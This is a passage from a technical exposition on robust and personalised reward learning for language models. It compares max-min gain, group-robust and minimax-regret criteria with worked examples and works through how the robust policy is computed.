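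The shared term, $E_{\text{shared}}$, comes from error in the shared features, so everyone's data help to reduce it. The personal term, $E_{\text{own}}$, comes from error in the user's $k$ personal weights, and only that user's comparisons reduce it. The personal term contains $\log(N/\delta)$ because the guarantee covers all $N$ users together. In the appendix proof, each user's error bound fails with probability at most $\delta/N$, so the probability that any of them fails is at most about $\delta$. The logarithm grows slowly with $N$. With $\delta = 0.05$, going from a thousand users to a million raises it from 9.9 to 16.8.

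For the logistic case, the paper mistakenly states that $\kappa$ and $\eta$ are equal. By its own definitions, $\eta$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function and $\kappa$ is one over that slope. The factor $\kappa^2/\eta^2$ in the shared term is therefore $\kappa^4$, not 1 as the printed equality implies. This is about 670 if rewards span a range of 1, and about 500 million if they span a range of 5. Like the constant in Theorem 1 of Zhan and colleagues, this factor probably exaggerates the difficulty, but learning the shared features may still take much more data than the printed formula suggests.

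The shared term also does not always vanish as more users join. Suppose $\psi$ is linear, with 4,096 raw features and 10 shared ones. For a thousand users, separate reward models would have about 4.1 million weights in total, while the joint model has 40,960 for the shared features and 10,000 personal ones. Ignoring the slope constants and a logarithm, the shared term is about $510/N_p$, compared with about $20/N_p$ for the personal term. With ten thousand users, the shared term falls to $141/N_p$, but it never falls below $100/N_p$, because every new user adds 10 personal weights to the class.

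Park and colleagues state the theorem for equal numbers of comparisons and say that it extends to unequal ones. When the numbers are unequal, the worst-served user is the one with few comparisons or poor coverage. The personal error bound for someone who makes 10 comparisons is ten times as wide as for someone who makes 1,000. In a dataset of mostly long answers, a user who likes very short ones may have a large $C_i$ however many comparisons they make.

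The theorem also requires a minimum number of comparisons per user, so that averages over each person's data are close to the true averages for every possible $\psi$. In the linear case, this minimum grows roughly in proportion to $d$. With 4,096 raw features, every user could have to make thousands of comparisons. Few people would do that, and requiring it defeats much of the purpose of sharing.

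### Tastes that few users have

Other users' data help only if their tastes are varied enough. Park and colleagues' diversity assumption concerns the $k \times N$ matrix whose columns are the users' personal weights. They assume that its smallest squared singular value is at least a constant times $N/k$, which means that every direction in the space of shared features must matter to a fair share of the users.

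Suppose there are two such features. All 1,000 users care about the first, clarity, and only five care about the second, each with a weight of 1. The total squared weight along the second feature is 5, while $N/k$ is 500. If the model can learn only one shared feature, the best fit will use it for clarity, because the five users supply 0.5% of the comparisons. If it can learn two, the extra one may instead fit chance patterns in the other 995 users' choices.

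This affects more than the comparator guarantee. The proof that the joint set contains the true rewards also uses the diversity assumption, so the five users could lose the safe-improvement guarantee as well. An appendix to the paper gives an alternative set, based on the total log-likelihood, that doesn't need the assumption. But for an individual user, the error bound that comes with it is

$$\kappa\, C_i \sqrt{\frac{c \log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{N_p}},$$

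which has no $N$ in the denominator. The proof controls only the squared error averaged over users, and one user's error can be $N$ times that average. In the linear example, the logarithm grows with all 50,960 weights of the joint model. A reward model fitted to one user's data alone has 4,096 weights, so its bound would be about 3.5 times smaller. For somebody with a rare taste, then, the theory gives no reason to expect that joint fitting helps.

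For a new user, the algorithm keeps the learned features fixed and fits only that user's $k$ weights. Theorem 3.2 gives the new user the same bound as before, except that $\log(1/\delta)$ replaces $\log(N/\delta)$. The new user still has to make comparisons, and their reward must be a weighted sum of features learned from earlier users' data, so the theorem does not cover someone who is the first to care about a certain quality.

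Theorem 3.3 shows how much of the cost is unavoidable. If the coverage measure is at most $\Lambda$ and each user makes enough comparisons, there are problems in which no method can guarantee any user regret below a constant times

$$\Lambda \sqrt{k/N_p}.$$

This lower bound doesn't depend on the number of users. Even if the shared features were known perfectly from other users' data, a user would need four times as many comparisons of their own to halve the bound. In the linear case, the upper bound is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{k}$, and Park and colleagues leave closing this gap as an open problem.

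### Clusters protect no individual

Training a language model for every user may be impractical, so Park and colleagues also propose training one policy per cluster of users. Their algorithm fits $K$ reward functions and assigns each user to the one that best explains their choices. Theorem 3.4 bounds the sum of all users' shortfalls.

A small total shortfall can still leave one user very badly served. If rewards span a range of 5 and the average shortfall of 1,000 users is at most 0.005, the total is at most 5. One user could bear all of it and get the worst possible response every time. The parts of the bound that depend on $N_p$ shrink only with its inverse fourth root, so halving them takes about 16 times as many comparisons. Another part measures how much users differ from the rest of their cluster, and more data do not remove it.

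The clustering algorithm has no robust step either. Each cluster's policy maximises a single fitted reward minus the reference's reward. With only one reward function, the subtraction doesn't change which policy is best, so the result is a nominal policy. Park and colleagues explain that a robust version would need a reward set for every possible assignment of users to clusters. Their theorem instead assumes good coverage for every policy and every user, a much stronger condition than coverage of one target.

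### One policy for everyone

Now suppose the developer can deploy only one policy. Let $\mathcal{R}_i$ be user $i$'s reward set, and let all users share one reference. The natural extension of the robust method takes the minimum over the union of the sets:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{i} \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}_i} g(\pi; r),$$

where $g$ is again the gain over the reference. If every $\mathcal{R}_i$ contains its user's true reward and an available policy reproduces the reference, the earlier proof applies unchanged, and no user does worse than the reference on average over the prompts.

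How well does the worst-off user do? Let $\pi^\circ$ be the policy that a developer who knew everyone's true reward would choose to make the smallest gain as large as possible, and let $V^\circ$ be that gain. Define user $i$'s estimation error as the amount by which their set could underrate this policy:

$$\varepsilon_i = g(\pi^\circ; r_i^*) - \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}_i} g(\pi^\circ; r).$$

Then

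$$\begin{aligned}
\min_i g(\hat\pi; r_i^*) &\ge \min_i \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}_i} g(\hat\pi; r) \\
&\ge \min_i \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}_i} g(\pi^\circ; r) \\
&= \min_i \big( g(\pi^\circ; r_i^*) - \varepsilon_i \big) \\
&\ge V^\circ - \max_i \varepsilon_i .
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because each set contains its user's true reward, and the second because $\hat\pi$ maximises the smallest gain over the union of the sets. The third follows from the definition of $\varepsilon_i$, and the last holds because no user's error exceeds the largest. The worst-off user's gain under $\hat\pi$ is therefore at most the largest estimation error below the highest worst-off gain that any single policy could achieve. Each $\varepsilon_i$ is at most the user's coverage coefficient for $\pi^\circ$ times the root-mean-square error on their comparisons, so each user's data need to cover this one policy.

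Suppose one user likes detailed answers and another likes brief ones. Relative to the reference, a detailed answer is worth 2 to the first user and −1 to the second, a brief answer is worth −1 to the first and 2 to the second, and a medium-length answer is worth 0.8 to both. Mixing detailed and brief answers equally gives each user 0.5 on average, so the best policy for the worst-off user always gives medium-length answers. But suppose the second user has made few comparisons, so the value of a medium-length answer to that user could be anywhere between 0.1 and 1.5. If the first user's error is smaller, the derivation guarantees the worst-off user a gain of only 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1.

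Even with no estimation error, both users get 1.2 units less than a policy of their own would give them. Closeness to $V^\circ$ is not closeness to anybody's best policy, and $V^\circ$ itself can be zero. Suppose the second user's reward is exactly the negative of the first's. Every gain for one is then an equal loss for the other, and

$$\min\{g(\pi; r_1^*),\, -g(\pi; r_1^*)\} = -|g(\pi; r_1^*)| \le 0.$$

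The policy can do no better than match the reference, so the guarantee gives every user a floor but does not ensure that the policy is nearly optimal for any of them.

When users are exactly opposed, the reference determines the outcome. In the earlier example, 69 people always choose A and 31 always choose B. If the reference is "always B", the robust policy always answers B, and the majority never get the response they want. The same happens to the minority if the reference is "always A". In both cases everyone's gain over the reference is zero. Giving each user a reference that they like does not help, because no single policy can match both "always A" and "always B". If the two responses differ by one unit for everyone, the highest minimum gain that any policy can achieve is then −0.5.

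Most disagreements are only partial, and because each user's gain is an average over prompts, two users can both benefit from a trade. If the two reward functions in the earlier example of medical and legal answers belong to different users, making both changes gives each user a gain of 0.75.

Park and colleagues offer another way to train one policy. It combines the users' reward functions into one before the max-min step:

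$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r_1, \dots, r_N) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \log\Big( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} e^{\alpha r_i} \Big).$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the combined reward approaches the average reward across users, and as $\alpha$ falls towards $-\infty$, it approaches the lowest reward that any user gives the trajectory. The paper's Theorem 4.1 bounds the shortfall under the combined reward, so it does not guarantee anything to individual users. Using the lowest reward is also a poor way to protect the worst-off user. Suppose one user values A at 2 and B at 0, and another values A at 0 and B at 2. The lowest reward is 0 for both responses, so the combined reward rates "always A" and an even mixture of A and B equally, even though "always A" gives the second user nothing and the mixture gives both users 1 on average.

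### Protecting groups

Much of the related work protects groups of people instead of individuals. It starts from the problem with fitting one reward to everyone. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that with unlimited data, the fitted choice probabilities become the average over groups, weighted by each group's share of the data. For a group with share $\eta_u$ and sufficiently distinctive preferences, the distance between its own choice probabilities and the fitted ones is at least

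$$(1 - \eta_u)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ says how much further this group is from some other group than the remaining groups are. With 69 people who always choose A and 31 who always choose B, $\epsilon$ is 1. The fitted probability of choosing A is 0.69, which is 0.31 away from the majority's and 0.69 away from the minority's, exactly as the formula says.

Their Theorem 1 converts this distance into a loss. It compares the group's own best policy with the policy that a single fitted reward produces, both with a KL penalty, and bounds the difference below by

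$$\frac{(1-\eta_u)\,\epsilon\,\lambda_\psi}{64\,L_\pi\,(\beta D)^2}.$$

Here $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, $D$ bounds the length of the feature vectors, and $L_\pi$ is a constant from the proof. The sketched proof squares the error in the reward weights, so $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ should probably be squared too, which would make the bound smaller but still positive. Chakraborty and colleagues call the theorem an impossibility result. It rules out serving a distinctive minority perfectly through one fitted reward, but doesn't settle how well one policy could serve everybody if the developer knew each group's reward.

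They then propose to maximise the smallest expected reward over groups:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{u} J(\pi; r_u) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Nobody knows which group each person belongs to, so the algorithm repeatedly assigns each person to the reward model that best fits their choices, then refits each model on the data from the people assigned to it.

Unlike the minimum over the union of reward sets, this objective uses a single fitted reward function for each group, so the policy can exploit that function's errors just as a nominal policy does. It also differs in subtracting no reference reward, so arbitrary constants help determine which group counts as worst off. If one group values response A at 1 and response B at 0, and the other group has the reverse values, the best policy without a KL penalty mixes the two responses equally. Adding 10 to both of the first group's rewards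 changes none of its choices, but it makes the second group worst off under every policy, so the best policy always answers B. Subtracting each group's reward for a common reference would remove this dependence on constants.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same idea to direct preference optimisation. They minimise the largest training loss of any group, where the loss measures how badly the policy's implied reward predicts that group's choices. They prove that the problem has an equilibrium between the policy and an adversary who sets the weights on the groups when the policy's scores are linear in fixed features and the initial policy is uniform.

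But a group with a high loss may have little to gain from training. Suppose one group chooses at random, so that no policy can bring its expected loss below $\log 2 = 0.69$. A second group picks the same favourite 95% of the time, and a well-fitted policy could reduce its loss to 0.20. The initial policy has a loss of 0.69 for both groups. Since the largest loss can't fall, the initial policy is already optimal by this criterion, even though training could help the second group.

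Ramesh and colleagues also put the group's name or description in the prompt, so the policy can answer each group differently. This makes their method closer to one policy per group than to one policy for everybody. They prove that taking the worst case over groups when choosing the policy, instead of when fitting the reward, leads to the same loss. This is because a policy that sees the group's name or description can choose the best answer for each group without trading one group off against another. In practice the groups still compete, because they share the model's parameters and some have more data than others.

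*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) bounds average welfare for every group at once, even when groups overlap. Its general bound holds however much a group's members disagree. The bound can be much tighter if some fixed mixture of responses gives the members nearly as much welfare, on average, as each would get from their own favourite response. This condition concerns only the group's own members, so disagreement elsewhere does not weaken the group's bound. But the guarantee is an average over members, so a member with unusual tastes can do badly even if the rest of the group agrees.

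### Are gains comparable between users?

Taking the minimum over users assumes that a gain of 1 for one person is comparable with a gain of 1 for another. The Bradley-Terry model supplies a common unit, but it measures how consistently people answer, which can differ from how much they care. A user who picks their favourite 95% of the time has a reward difference of about 3. Someone who cares just as much but clicks carelessly, and picks their favourite 62% of the time, has a difference of about 0.5. *MixDPO* (2026) makes the related criticism that most methods for diverse preferences let people want different things but assume their preferences are equally strong or reliable.

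How consistently users answer can change the policy considerably. Suppose the system can give response P, which is worth 3 more than the reference to a careful user and nothing extra to a careless one, or response Q, which is worth 0.5 more to the careless user and nothing extra to the careful one. The smaller gain is largest when the two gains are equal, which happens when the policy gives P 14% of the time and Q 86%. If both users answered carefully, the split would be even. The careless user gets their favourite more often because their measured gains are smaller, so a user might benefit from answering some questions at random.

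The sign of a user's gain does not depend on the scale of their reward function, because multiplying the function by any positive number multiplies the gain by the same number. Checking that every user does at least as well as under the reference policy therefore requires no comparison between users. Scale matters only when the developer picks one policy among those that are safe for everyone.

Nash's bargaining rule, which Park and colleagues discuss as an alternative, makes that choice without a common scale. It maximises the product of the users' gains over the reference policy, which serves as the fallback. Rescaling one user's reward multiplies every product by the same number, so the best policy stays the same. In the example, the rule gives P and Q equally often, however careless either user is. A developer could keep the floor by applying the rule only to policies that are safe for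 everyone, but this would no longer maximise the worst-off user's gain on the Bradley-Terry scale.

### When one user holds everyone back

The other main objection is that a single user can block a change that nearly everybody wants. Suppose the only available change is worth 2 to each of 999 users and −0.1 to one. Any use of it makes the smallest gain negative, so robust optimisation keeps the reference policy and the 999 get nothing. Ramesh and colleagues concede that their worst-case objective might be too conservative and lower average performance.

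A user can block a change without opposing it. Suppose a new user has made no comparisons, so their reward set contains every weight vector up to a certain length. The set then also contains the negative of each reward function in it. By the argument for opposed users, no policy has a positive certified gain once this set joins the union, so adding one unknown user cancels everyone else's certified gain.

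More data from that user would solve this problem. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of questions among users. It measures the loss from not asking a question as the expected squared error in predicting the answer. If every group must reach some minimum average utility, its method first asks each group the questions whose answers are predicted worst, until the group reaches that minimum. It then uses the remaining questions where the prediction errors are largest, regardless of group. For the union of reward sets, the most valuable questions would be those that reduce the largest estimation error on policies worth deploying.

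A user can also exaggerate. Park and colleagues give an example in which labellers report probabilities for two answers, and the system takes the lowest reported probability for each answer and rescales the results to sum to 1. All labellers but one report 20% for the first answer, and the remaining labeller believes 60%. If everyone is honest, the result for that answer is 33%. If that labeller reports 87% instead, the result is the 60% they wanted. The paper proposes charging labellers for the harm their reports do to others, and proves that honesty is then each labeller's best strategy. The charge discourages exaggeration but does not reduce the influence of a user who sincerely holds an extreme view.

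When the disagreement is sincere, the best solution is to give the unusual user a different policy, if that is feasible. Otherwise, the developer can take the minimum over group averages. If the one opponent is grouped with 99 of the satisfied users, the average gain falls only from 2 to 1.98, so the change goes ahead, but the guarantee then covers the group as a whole and not that person.

A more transparent compromise is to set a maximum loss $t$, rule out every policy under which any user's worst plausible gain is below $-t$, and choose the remaining policy with the highest average gain. With known rewards and $t = 0.1$, the policy in the example would adopt the change in full. With $t = 0.05$, it would use the change half the time, so each of the 999 users would gain 1 and the remaining user would lose 0.05. Users would then know the largest average loss the developer was willing to impose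 on any of them, though each person's loss would still be measured in units that depend on how consistently they answer.

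## Measuring the worst case by regret instead of by gain

The robust policy can give up a lot of reward for its guarantee. In the running example it always answers A, which forgoes 3.81 units of reward if C is as good as the data allow. One proposed remedy is to judge a policy by its worst regret, the most it can fall short of the best policy for the same reward function. Most of the criticism behind this proposal concerns methods that maximise the worst value, meaning the worst expected reward with no reference subtracted, and only some of it applies to the gain.

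### The charge of excessive caution

Suppose two reward functions are plausible. Under the first, every policy does badly, with an expected reward of 0 for policy X and 0.1 for policy Y. Under the second, X has 10 and Y has 0.2. Maximising the worst value means choosing Y, because the adversary always picks the first function, where the two policies differ by only 0.1. The difference of 9.8 under the second function doesn't affect the choice.

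Subtracting a reference's expected reward removes part of this problem, because it cancels anything that lowers the reward of every response by the same amount. But suppose the reference has an expected reward of 0 under both functions. The smallest gain is then 0 for X and 0.1 for Y, so the gain criterion also chooses Y. The criticism that the worst case is too cautious therefore applies to the gain criterion too, at least when a policy has a large upside and a small downside.

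*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) illustrates the criticism with a newsvendor who buys papers at 0.1 and sells them at 2. The newsvendor estimates that demand is roughly normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, but is unsure of this distribution. The best order under the estimate is 116.6 papers. The order that maximises the worst expected profit over nearby distributions is only 111.5, even though an unsold paper costs 0.1 and a missed sale costs 1.9. The smaller order earns less than the larger one under a large share of the nearby normal distributions, and the shortfall there is much bigger than its advantage elsewhere.

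### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret as a rule for decisions under uncertainty. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-Based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied it to planning for a user who cannot state a precise reward function. The planner knows only a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible ones. For each policy and each reward function in the set, it computes the regret, takes the largest regret over the set, and then chooses the policy for which this largest regret is smallest:

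$$\min_{\pi} \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big( \max_{\beta} J(\beta; r) - J(\pi; r) \Big).$$

Here $\beta$ is the policy one would have chosen knowing $r$. In the example with X and Y, the solution uses X 99% of the time, because doing so loses at most about 0.1.

A policy's worst regret is the largest amount by which it could fall short of any available policy under any plausible reward function. Minimax regret is therefore the gain criterion with an adversary who chooses both the reference policy and the reward function.

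This changes the answer in the running example. In the box of intervals for a slackness of 2, A's advantage over B is between 0.38 and 1.25, and C's is between −1.00 and 4.19. If the policy answers C with probability $q$ and A otherwise, its regret is $3.81(1-q)$ when C's advantage is highest and A's is lowest, and $2.25q$ in the opposite case. The worst-case regret is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at $q = 0.63$ and gives a regret of 1.41. The minimax regret policy therefore answers C most of the time, based on only four comparisons.

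Regan and Boutilier also use regret to choose what to ask the user next, with questions about whether a reward exceeds some bound. In the running example, asking whether C is at least 1 unit better than B would reduce the worst regret to 0.23 if the answer is yes and to 0.49 if it is no. Asking whether A is at least 0.8 better than B would leave it above 1.2 either way, so the question about C is far more useful.

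Computing minimax regret is intractable in general. Regan and Boutilier's later paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, approximates it with a set of policies, each best under some plausible reward function. The method adds and removes policies as the user answers questions, because the full set is usually too large to be useful.

### A Wasserstein set for language models

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a case that is much easier to solve. For one prompt with $n$ possible responses, the fitted rewards form a vector $\hat r = (\hat r_1, \dots, \hat r_n)$, with the highest first. Because users differ, the paper's set contains distributions over reward vectors instead of single vectors, and it includes every distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\delta$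 of the fitted vector.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the average distance one has to move probability to turn one into the other. When one of them is a single point, all the probability has to move to that point. In the version the algorithm uses, a distribution $P$ is then in the set if

$$\mathbb{E}_{R \sim P}\big[\|R - \hat r\|_1\big] \le \delta,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences over all responses.

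For the adversary, choosing a distribution $P$ from this set is equivalent to choosing a reward vector $s$ from the ball $\|s - \hat r\|_1 \le \delta$. Expected reward is linear in the reward vector, so only the mean of $P$ affects how a policy scores. The distance from the mean to $\hat r$ is at most the average distance of the draws, so the mean always lies in the ball. Conversely, any vector $s$ in the ball is the mean of the distribution that puts all its probability on $s$.

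The reduction also means that the guarantee covers only the average user. If 69 people value A at 1 and B at 0, and 31 people have the opposite values, the averages are 0.69 and 0.31, and always answering A has no regret. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (Bitar, 2024) studies the other convention, ex post regret, which compares a decision with the best one for each outcome separately. If the outcome is which user turns up, always answering A has an ex post regret of 0.31. It is still the best single policy by that measure when the shares are known, but its regret now includes the loss to the 31 people.

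Wang and colleagues then solve the adversary's problem exactly. For a given policy and a given benchmark policy, the shortfall is linear in the adversary's changes, so the whole budget may as well go on one response. Raising response $i$ by $\delta$ gives $\hat r_i + \delta$ to a benchmark that always chooses it, and $\langle \pi, \hat r\rangle + \delta\pi_i$ to the policy, where $\langle \pi, \hat r\rangle$ is the policy's expected fitted reward. The worst regret is therefore

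$$\delta + \max_i\,(\hat r_i - \delta \pi_i) - \langle \pi, \hat r \rangle.$$

The threatening response is one with a high fitted reward that the policy rarely gives. Each unit of probability on response $i$ lowers $\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i$ by $\delta$, so the best policy brings the leading responses down to a common level $t^*$, like water finding its level:

$$\pi_i = \frac{(\hat r_i - t^*)_+}{\delta} \ \text{ for } i \ge 2, \qquad \pi_1 = 1 - \sum_{i \ge 2} \pi_i,$$

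where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. Usually $t^*$ is the level $t_0$ at which $\sum_i (\hat r_i - t_0)_+ = \delta$. It is higher when the total gap between the top response and its active rivals exceeds $\delta$, because hedging against all of them would then cost more than it saves.

That exception matters when there are many rivals. With $\delta = 0.5$, a top response at 1.0 and one rival at 0.8, the policy hedges. With three rivals at 0.8, the gaps add up to 0.6, and the policy always gives the top response, as the nominal policy would. Fiechtner and Blanchet similarly found that, for strictly convex quadratic losses and Wasserstein distances of order two or more, the nominal decision minimises the worst regret at every radius. A developer who adopts regret for its robustness may therefore end up with the nominal policy.

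Solving each prompt separately also assumes that the policy can set its probabilities for one prompt without changing those for other prompts. A language model can only approximate this because its prompts share parameters.

### Three criteria on one example

Take three responses with fitted rewards $\hat r = (1.0, 0.8, 0.2)$ and a budget of $\delta = 0.5$.

For the worst value, the adversary lowers the response that the policy gives most often, so the policy maximises $\langle \pi, \hat r\rangle - 0.5\max_i \pi_i$. Wang and colleagues prove that an equal split over the top few responses is always optimal. The candidates are:

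- the first response alone, with $1.0 - 0.5 = 0.5$;
- the first two equally, with $0.9 - 0.25 = 0.65$;
- all three equally, with $0.667 - 0.167 = 0.5$.

The answer is $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. The adversary can lower the first response by 0.35 and the second by 0.15, which brings both to 0.65. No policy can then score above 0.65, and the fitted difference between the two best responses disappears.

For the gain, let the reference give each response a third of the time. The adversary can now exploit only departures from the reference, so the smallest gain is

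$$\langle \pi - \mu_{\text{ref}}, \hat r\rangle - 0.5\max_i |\pi_i - \tfrac13|.$$

Moving probability $m$ from the third response to the first raises the fitted reward by $0.8m$ and exposure by $0.5m$, so the certified gain rises by $0.3m$. The third response has no probability left at $m = 1/3$, where the certified gain is $0.3/3 = 0.10$. Moving probability from the second response to the first would then raise the fitted reward by only 0.2 per unit and exposure by 0.5, so the answer is $(0.67, 0.33, 0)$.

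For regret, the water level satisfies $(1.0 - t) + (0.8 - t) = 0.5$, so $t = 0.65$. The second response has probability $(0.8 - 0.65)/0.5 = 0.3$, and the first has the remaining 0.7. The fitted reward is $0.7 + 0.24 = 0.94$, and the worst regret is $0.5 + 0.65 - 0.94 = 0.21$.

The table scores all these policies, and the nominal one, on each criterion.

| Policy | Chosen by | Worst value | Worst gain over uniform | Worst regret |
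|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | Fitted reward | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Worst value | **0.65** | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | Gain | 0.60 | **0.10** | 0.23 |
| (0.7, 0.3, 0) | Regret | 0.59 | 0.09 | **0.21** |

The worst-value policy has a larger worst-case regret than the nominal policy, which supports the criticism that the worst-value policy is too cautious. The gain and regret policies are close to each other here, but how close they are depends on the reference and the budget.

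### What a user can count on

The gain criterion guarantees that the user does at least as well as under a known baseline, provided their true reward is in the set and the system can match the baseline. It does not limit how much better they could have done.

A bound on regret limits that missed opportunity, but it allows a result below the baseline. If the current system always gives the first response, the gain criterion with that system as the reference leaves it unchanged. The regret policy moves 30% of the probability to the second response, so if the first response is worth 1.5, users get 1.29, which is 0.21 less than they had. The possible loss is larger in the running example. The regret policy's worst gain over "always B" is $0.37 \times 0.38 - 0.63 \times 1.00 = -0.49$, while always answering A is sure to gain 0.38.

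The size of a regret, unlike the sign of a gain, also depends on how consistently the user answers comparisons. The worst value of 0.65 is even harder to interpret, because it depends on where the fitted reward model happened to put its zero, which comparisons do not determine. Adding 10 to all of a user's rewards would take them out of the ball without affecting the gain or regret guarantees.

The criteria also behave differently as uncertainty grows. With a large enough budget, the gain policy returns to the reference. The regret policy approaches the uniform distribution. At $\delta = 2$ it is $(0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$, and it is flatter at larger budgets. Wang and colleagues regard this as complete hedging, which they consider desirable. But a language model that sampled uniformly from all possible responses would almost always produce random characters, and a developer who knew nothing about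 the rewards would surely rather keep the current model.

With other reward sets, more uncertainty can make the regret policy take more risk. In the running example, raising the slackness from 2 to 8 increases the policy's share of C from 63% to 67%, because C's possible upside grows faster than its downside. The policy's worst gain over "always B" falls to about −2.3. Fiechtner and Blanchet respond to this objection by arguing that whether uncertainty increases or reduces risk-taking ought to depend on the balance of upside and downside. That seems right for a newsvendor with cheap papers. It is less reassuring when the upside comes from a lack of data, because that is where reward models make the errors that policies exploit.

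### How far the case against value counts against gain

Wang and colleagues give two theoretical reasons to prefer regret to value. One applies when the fitted rewards put the responses in the right order, even if their sizes are wrong. The regret policy's expected true reward is then at least as high as the worst-value policy's. The proof shows that for every $j$, the regret policy gives the top $j$ responses at least as much total probability as the worst-value policy does. In the three-response example, it gives the best response a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5.

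The assumption is strong. If the ranking is right, the nominal policy is optimal and robustness is unnecessary. The theorem favours whichever method hedges less, but the danger in the running example is that C may be ranked first by luck.

The theorem doesn't extend to the gain criterion. With "always the first response" as the reference, the gain policy never hedges, so it does better than the regret policy under every strictly rank-preserving reward. With the uniform reference, which policy does better depends on the budget $\delta$. The regret policy gives the best response a probability of 0.70 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 0.64 at $\delta = 0.7$, while the gain policy gives it 0.67 at both. Above $\delta = 0.8$, the gain policy stays at the uniform reference, and the regret policy again gives the best response more probability.

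The other reason concerns coverage. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of responses in the data, and suppose the average absolute error of the fitted reward under $\mu$ is at most $\varepsilon$. For a single prompt, let $\pi^*$ be the best permitted policy under the true reward. Wang and colleagues bound the shortfall from $\pi^*$ by $2\varepsilon$ times

$$\max_y \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\mu(y)} \ \text{ for value}, \qquad \max_{\beta}\max_y \frac{|\beta(y) - \pi^*(y)|}{\mu(y)} \ \text{ for regret},$$

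where $\beta$ ranges over the policies that are best under some plausible reward function. They call the first quantity absolute concentrability and the second relative concentrability. Suppose every permitted policy gives some response about 20% of the time, with differences of at most one percentage point, and the response makes up 0.1% of the data. Its absolute ratio is about 200, but its relative ratio is at most 10, because the exposure that the policies share cancels.

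The gain criterion has the same advantage. The comparator argument from the section on guarantees, applied to this set, gives a shortfall of at most $2\varepsilon$ times

$$\max_y \frac{|\mu_{\text{ref}}(y) - \pi^*(y)|}{\mu(y)}.$$

As in the gain bound, exposure that the target shares with the reference cancels in the regret bound. The coverage coefficient of Zhan and colleagues is relative in the same sense. But the gain bound involves one comparison policy, which the developer chose, while the regret bound takes the worst case over all plausible comparison policies.

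That can make the regret bound much weaker. In the running example, A makes up 48% of the responses in the data, B 50% and C 2%. Suppose A is truly best and C remains plausible. The coefficient is about 2.1 for both value and gain with "always B" as the reference, but it is 52 for regret, because C is a possible benchmark and people have hardly ever compared it. The coverage argument is therefore a good argument against value when the plausible best policies resemble each other, but it gives no general reason to prefer regret to gain. Regret did better than value in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but those experiments did not include gain.

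The missed opportunity is the part of the criticism that remains, and a developer can reduce it without abandoning the baseline. One way is to minimise the worst regret while considering only policies whose worst gain over the reference is at least zero. In the running example, the resulting policy answers C about 28% of the time and A otherwise. It still cannot do worse than "always B" under any reward function in the box. Its worst regret is 2.76, compared with 3.81 for always answering A, but it gives up the whole certified gain of 0.38.

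## Computing the robust policy

The running example has three responses and two uncertain differences, so one can find the robust policy by hand. A language model can give more responses than any computer could list, and its reward model may have billions of parameters. Developers therefore solve a simpler problem, either by restricting the reward set or by replacing a constraint with a penalty. Each simplification keeps only some of the guarantees.

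### The exact case: a linear programme

Suppose there are finitely many trajectories and the policy can produce any distribution over them. The policy, the reference and a reward function are then lists of numbers with one entry per trajectory, and the gain is $(\pi - \mu_{\text{ref}})^\top r$. Suppose also that linear inequalities define the reward set, $\{r : Ar \le b\}$, as they do for the box of intervals. For a fixed policy, finding the worst gain is a linear programme, and every linear programme has a dual problem with the same value:

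$$\min_{r:\, Ar \le b} (\pi - \mu_{\text{ref}})^\top r \;=\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0,\; A^\top \lambda = \mu_{\text{ref}} - \pi} -b^\top \lambda.$$

The dual is a maximisation, so it merges with the maximisation over policies. One linear programme then gives both the robust policy and the certified gain:

$$\max_{\pi,\,\lambda}\; -b^\top \lambda \quad \text{subject to} \quad A^\top \lambda = \mu_{\text{ref}} - \pi, \quad \lambda \ge 0, \quad \pi \ge 0, \quad \textstyle\sum_\tau \pi_\tau = 1.$$

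The problem stays small because the vector $\lambda$ has one entry for each inequality. With 50 responses and an interval for each of the 49 advantages over the reference response, the box has $2^{49}$ corners, about 560 trillion, but $\lambda$ has only 98 entries.

In the running example with a slackness of 2 per pair and "always B" as the reference, the programme reduces to maximising $0.38\,\pi_A - 1.00\,\pi_C$, so the policy always answers A. The entries of $\lambda$ show which bound limits the certified gain. The entry for A's lower bound is 1, so raising that bound by 0.01 would raise the gain by 0.01. The entries for C's bounds are 0, so narrowing C's interval slightly would not change the gain.

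The likelihood-based set has a curved boundary, but it is convex if the reward class is convex, because the log-likelihood is a concave function of the reward differences. A standard convex solver can then handle small problems. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and the reward functions that a neural network can represent do not form a convex set. Zhan and colleagues say that their max-min step is computationally hard in general.

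### Linear rewards with an ellipsoid

If rewards are linear in known features, the number of trajectories stops mattering. Let

$$u(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[\phi(\tau)]$$

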